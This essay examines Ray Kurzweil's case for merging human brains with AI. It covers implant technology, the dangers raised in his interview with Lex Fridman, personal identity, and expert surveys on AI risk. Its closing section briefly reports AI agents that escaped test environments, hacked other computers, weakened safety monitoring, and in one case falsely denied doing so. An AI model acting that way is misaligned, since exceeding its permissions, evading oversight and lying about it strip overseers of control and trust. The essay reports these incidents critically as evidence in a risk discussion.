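Existing devices mostly connect to areas that control movement. Neuralink, the best-known company, has implanted chips in roughly a dozen people, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026). Surgeons must drill through the skull to insert the implant, which has 1,024 electrodes. When a paralysed patient tries to move a hand, the electrodes pick up the activity of nearby neurons, and software trained on that patient's patterns moves a cursor. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first patient had reached about 8 bits per second, where a bit is the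 information in one choice between two equally likely options.

Its competitor Synchron threads a device with 16 electrodes through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull but picks up much less brain activity. Paradromics, another competitor, uses 421 electrodes and has reported more than 200 bits per second in sheep, measured by using the animals' brain activity to identify the sounds they were hearing. That figure shows how much information the hardware can carry, but it is weak evidence of how fast a person could express a thought.

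All of these results involve reading signals from the brain, where progress is real. Reading devices also have an advantage because the patient can practise and the software can adapt until the output matches what the patient intends. Writing information into the brain works mainly for the senses. A cochlear implant, for example, stimulates the auditory nerve, and the brain interprets the result as sound because it already has the machinery for hearing. Nobody can write in a fact or a line of reasoning, even slowly, because a device would have to identify which of billions of neurons hold the relevant ideas in that particular brain and change them without disturbing anything else.

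A weaker link is much easier to imagine. A device could read a silent question, send it to an AI and play the answer as speech that only the user hears. This would do most of what Kurzweil says he wants from a phone in his head. But the thinking would still happen in the AI, and the user would have to listen to the answer and understand it.

The speed of human thought may limit brain implants more than the speed of the connection does. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human thought and behaviour run at about 10 bits per second, while our senses take in about a billion. They got similar rates from typing and other skilled tasks. If they are right, Neuralink's cursor is already close to the limit, and a faster connection would help little because the user couldn't think fast enough to use it. Britton Sauerbrei and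 Andrew Pruszynski replied in 2025 that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does, such as the constant adjustments that keep a moving body balanced. That is a good objection to using 10 bits per second as a figure for the whole brain, but it helps Kurzweil less, because he wants to speed up deliberate thought. A better answer for him would be that the added modules do their own thinking and so escape the limit. Most of the thinking would then happen outside the biological brain, which matters for whether the result is still the same person.

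In September 2026, Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, which is developing a brain interface that doesn't require surgery. The user would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, and magnetic coils in a cap would steer them and use them to read or stimulate neurons. The particles are much simpler than nanobots because the cap controls them. Oreskovic reports that the company has raised $27 million, is running experiments on mice, and showed visitors a non-working mock-up of the cap. Subsense plans to start with medical uses and offer a consumer product later.

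That leaves little time before the end of the 2030s. Neuralink took about eight years from its founding to its first human patient, even though it used electrodes, which scientists already understood fairly well. AI could speed up the research, but companies would still have to test the devices on people. Kurzweil told Fridman that Moderna designed its COVID vaccine in two days and then spent ten months testing it (24:02). He expects simulations to cut testing to days as well, though he admits that simulating a whole body is "a little bit more complicated" (24:17). Regulators would probably want to follow real users for years before approving something that permanently alters how healthy people think. By 2039, paralysed patients will probably have a better implant, but a link that lets ordinary people think with the cloud seems unlikely.

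Kurzweil has lately described the merger in a way that doesn't require an implant. Asked about merging our brains with AI in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says that people have already put language into machines, and that this is "a way of us expanding who we are". By that standard, the merger has already begun. In 2022 he predicted something more specific to Fridman, a direct connection to the neocortex.

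## Would merging with AI answer the dangers Fridman raised?

Merging with AI would address only one of the dangers Fridman raised, that people will fall behind their machines, and it would probably come too late to prevent that. It would not prevent a nuclear war or an engineered plague. It also would not ensure that the AI shares its user's aims, a problem the two men barely discussed.

### What they said about danger

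Fridman asked about risk from roughly 38:00 to 56:00. Kurzweil replied that most technology "increases our abilities" (39:59) and that a larger share of the population works today, even though machines have taken over the jobs of a century ago. He did not give the probability Fridman wanted. He showed a chart that, as Fridman described it, plotted income per person since 1774. Rising incomes suggest that machines have helped workers overall, but they don't show that a larger share of people work.

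Fridman then asked whether this time would be different. Kurzweil answered that it depends on "how quickly we can merge with this type of intelligence" (42:24). If the main problems with language models were solved before people had enhanced themselves, he said, "that might be a negative scenario" (42:43). His optimism about jobs therefore depends on the merger as well as on two centuries of growth.

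On inequality, Kurzweil compared the brain link to mobile phones. Early phones were expensive and "did almost nothing" (44:24), and by the time they worked well, most people could afford one. He said he probably wouldn't be the first to put a device in his own brain, because early versions would have limitations. The phone comparison is reasonable as a forecast of prices, but Fridman worried that the first people to merge would use their new abilities to get richer much faster than everyone else, and early phones gave their owners no such advantage.

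Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, asks who would own the computers that digital minds ran on, and predicts that the technology's owners would never let ordinary people join them. That prediction seems too confident, since AI companies have so far tried to sell to as many people as possible. The question about ownership is harder to dismiss, because a person whose brain was linked to someone else's computers could lose most of their mind if they stopped paying.

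When Fridman asked what worried him most, Kurzweil said "it's hard to choose" (49:42). He began with nuclear war, recalling school drills in which children hid under their desks. He then described an engineered virus that spreads easily and causes no symptoms for a month, by which time everybody has it. When Fridman asked about nanobots, Kurzweil said some might copy themselves in the natural environment until they had destroyed all biological life, a scenario usually called grey goo. His preferred brain link would also use nanobots, though ones that only relay signals would not need to copy themselves.

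Finally, Fridman asked whether superintelligent AI would help us survive or destroy us. Kurzweil replied, "I think so, but we do have to be mindful of these dangers" (55:47), apparently meaning that it would help.

Almost everything on this list is either something people might do with a technology or an accident with one. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend, hardly came up. The two men came closest at 49:10, when Fridman asked about AI systems that learn to divide people because division keeps users on social media. Kurzweil said he had some concerns and mentioned his book's chapter on the perils of AI, but then turned to the topic of misinformation. His 2005 book had a similar gap. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, praised its detailed treatment of threats from genetic engineering and nanotechnology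 but found that it did not adequately address those from AI.

### The best case for merging

Kurzweil's best argument is that people build AI, train it on human writing and use it for their own purposes, so it is not a rival species. He told Fridman that an AI brain "is really an emulation of human beings" (21:57). In Fortune in November 2026, he said, "It did not come from Mars. We created that." In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an article adapted from his book, Kurzweil (2024) adds that developers have strong incentives to make AI beneficial because it has to win acceptance in the market.

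If people also extend their own minds with AI, they do not have to compete with it. Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink, has also argued that "some sort of merger" could keep humans from becoming obsolete, according to Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that we could merge successfully or be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, as Torres recounts. A bootloader is a program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

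Kurzweil also points to how well things have gone so far. He told Fridman about a poll in which 70% of people thought extreme poverty had got worse and only 1% knew it had fallen by half. Life expectancy and literacy have also risen. These gains matter, and people do underestimate them, but we can learn little from them about rare disasters, because life can improve for decades before one happens. The fact that people made AI is not very reassuring either, because people also made the nuclear weapons at the top of his list.

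Kurzweil identifies a weakness in the market argument. He writes that military powers have strong reasons to race for superintelligence, and that a race makes them more likely to neglect alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims match what people want. Customers' ability to refuse a bad product offers little protection against another country's army.

He also expects AI to strengthen our defences, and his example was Moderna's two-day design of its COVID vaccine. According to Kurzweil, the company simulated billions of mRNA sequences, predicted what each would do to a person, and picked the best. Two days is about right, since Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a sequence on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. But they were that fast because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already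 knew which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. The case shows the value of earlier laboratory work and is poor evidence that simulation can replace it. Ten months of testing would also still be a long time to wait if a virus had already spread unnoticed for a month.

### The years before the link

On Kurzweil's schedule, AI reaches human level in 2029 and the brain link arrives in the 2030s. So for one to ten years, the world would have powerful AI and unenhanced people, the situation he called negative. The gap is longer in the jacket copy of his 2024 book, where AI vastly outstrips us during the 2030s and we will be able to connect our brains to it "by 2045". In some ways the gap has already opened, because models can now do the reasoning that those of 2022 could not, while only a small number of patients have implants.

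Kurzweil might reply that phones and chatbots already enhance us, but his own case for nanobots implies that this enhancement is not enough. He told Fridman that he was much smarter with his phone than without it, yet he also said that we would need to connect our brains to AI through nanobots because "otherwise it would be hard for us to compete with it" (52:33).

He could also argue that human-level AI would speed up work on the link. It may, but people would then be trusting AI to help design a device to go inside their heads before they had the device that was supposed to protect them. The AI would already have to be safe, so somebody would have to solve misalignment without the merger.

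A gap of a few years could matter a great deal if AI began to improve itself. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, asked researchers about an argument that once AI did nearly all research and development, it could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. If progress sped up like this soon after 2029, a brain link in 2035 might come too late to affect the outcome.

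Slowing AI down would be another way to narrow the gap, but Kurzweil has opposed this. In March 2023, an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained that he had not signed because the criterion was too vague and because those who paused might fall far behind those who didn't. He also thought a pause would delay progress in medicine and renewable energy. The risk of falling behind is a serious objection to any pause that only some developers join. His only alternative, however, was to handle safety "in a more tailored way", and he didn't say what that would involve.

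### Who would be in control?

If the link arrives in time and multiplies the brain's modules by a million, as Kurzweil hopes, the biological part would make up a millionth of the whole. If every module did an equal share of the thinking, the biological part would contribute about one second of every eleven and a half days of thought.

Kurzweil saw this problem by 2024. He writes that the nonbiological part of our minds will grow exponentially while the biological part stays the same, and asks where human decision-making will be once our thoughts are largely nonbiological. He doesn't answer the question, but recommends that we stop relying on an "unstable distinction between humans and AI" and concentrate on making AI systems safe. This is good advice, but it means that alignment has to address the dangers that in 2022 he seemed to expect the merger to address.

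A small part can control a much larger one if it can tell what the larger one is doing, as a driver can tell where a lorry is going. Kurzweil concedes that we won't fully understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, even if it explains them. He compares us to a Go champion listening to a far stronger program describe its strategy. He sees promise in research on "eliciting latent knowledge", which aims to make an AI report everything relevant that it knows instead of what it predicts people want to hear. This research would be useful with or without an implant.

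Companies that invest in brain interfaces expect them to give people more control. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs*, which announces the company's backing for a laboratory developing such devices, argues that technology becomes more useful whenever people gain a more direct way to express intent, and describes the laboratory's mission as increasing human ability and agency. A brain link might help when an AI misunderstands what someone wants, because it could convey more of what the person means. It would not help if the AI understood the person perfectly but pursued something else. If the link could also write to the brain, such an AI could use it to change what the person wanted.

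Merging also leaves open whose aims should count. In Fortune, Altman asks, "aligned to whose values?" A merger could give every user a perfectly obedient extension of their own mind, and one of those users might want to make the virus Kurzweil described. Kurzweil acknowledges this, writing in 2024 that the technology will enhance our intelligence "regardless of our values", and he proposes distributing the powers of AI widely. That would make it harder for one group to dominate everyone else, but it would also give more people the means to engineer a virus.

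### Would it still be you?

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that a person who merges with AI might not survive the process. If they don't, merging would replace them with AI rather than protect them from it. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider imagines someone who adds a memory chip, then years later a chip that connects to the internet, and then continues to add more. She asks when the result stops being the same person.

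Fridman asked Kurzweil whether the version of him that existed in 500 years would be the same person. "Am I the same person I was when I was 20 or 10?" he replied (1:32:32). He explained the theory behind this answer in his 2005 book, in a passage that Nautilus reproduces. He wrote that the molecules in our bodies constantly change, so a person must be something like the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The pattern lasts even though the water is different every moment.

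Schneider's main objection to this theory is that patterns can be copied. She uses an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. When the scan ends, he is still in the machine and still ill. The android has the same pattern and also believes it is Jake, but they can't both be him. She suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, which the man in the scanner does and the android does not.

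This is a strong argument against uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer and leaving the body behind. It is much weaker against a brain link, because the brain stays where it is and nobody makes a copy. One theory Schneider discusses holds that a person is essentially their brain. On that theory, someone with a link survives, with a very large system attached to their brain.

Kurzweil's own theory causes him more trouble, because a stream's pattern stays the same as its water changes, whereas a merger would keep the old neurons and add a million times as much new pattern around them. His comparison with childhood works better, since a ten-year-old's mind changes enormously by adulthood and we still call the adult the same person. No theory of identity specifies exactly how much change is too much, so Schneider has not shown that the merged person would be someone else. But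 anyone who offers the merger as a way for humanity to survive would need a better answer than that people have always changed.

### Seventy-seven years without a nuclear attack

When Fridman asked about nuclear war, Kurzweil said that 77 years had passed since 1945 without another bomb going off "through anger" (55:22). He still called nuclear war a worry, but thought we would avoid it. In 2024, he credited our species with "the wisdom to refrain" from using these weapons and took this as a sign that we can handle AI responsibly too.

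The record is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the chance of a nuclear attack had been 1% every year, the world would have had a 46% chance of going 77 years without one, and at 2% a year, a 21% chance. So the record makes a very high annual risk unlikely but is consistent with 1%, and at that rate an attack between 2022 and 2100 would be slightly more likely than not. Luck has also played a part. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

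People can only observe a past that they survived, which also makes disasters that would kill everyone look less likely than they were. Imagine a thousand inhabited planets, each with a 90% chance of a plague that kills everyone on it. About a hundred would escape, and the people there might conclude from their plague-free history that they had always been safe, even though nine planets in ten had died. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper.

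The effect is partial for nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors to record it, but complete for a virus that kills everybody. Kurzweil came close to this point when he said that if viruses could spread easily and kill us, "we wouldn't exist" (51:33). He used it to explain why such viruses don't normally occur. Even if he were right about natural viruses, his explanation wouldn't apply to one that somebody designed. And we have no record of living alongside machines more intelligent than ourselves.

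### The danger they passed over

Many AI researchers were already worried about the worst outcomes when Kurzweil and Fridman spoke. Grace and colleagues finished their 2022 survey six weeks before the episode appeared. They asked how likely it was that the long-run effect of AI better than people at every task would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction. The mean answer was 14%, and 48% of respondents gave at least 10%. In the larger 2023 survey, the mean fell to 9% and the share giving at least 10% fell to 38%. The median was 5% in both surveys.

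Some of that risk might have nothing to do with misalignment, so another question is more relevant. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 661 researchers how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. About half put the chance at 10% or more.

Still, 68% of the researchers surveyed in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. They are experts in building AI rather than in forecasting, and experienced forecasters have been much less worried. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate such a number. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction above 10%. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*,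 agrees with a critic who thought Hubinger had made the figure up. But even a 0.38% chance of extinction would have justified a few minutes of discussion in an interview that lasted an hour and a half.

AI systems in use now also provide evidence. During 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had got out of test environments and hacked other computers. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. None of these incidents came close to threatening humanity, and OpenAI thought the agents might only have been too persistent in finishing their tasks. If the agents had misunderstood their instructions, a more direct link to the user's brain might have helped. But one of them then falsely denied what it had done, and understanding the user better would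 not have made it honest.
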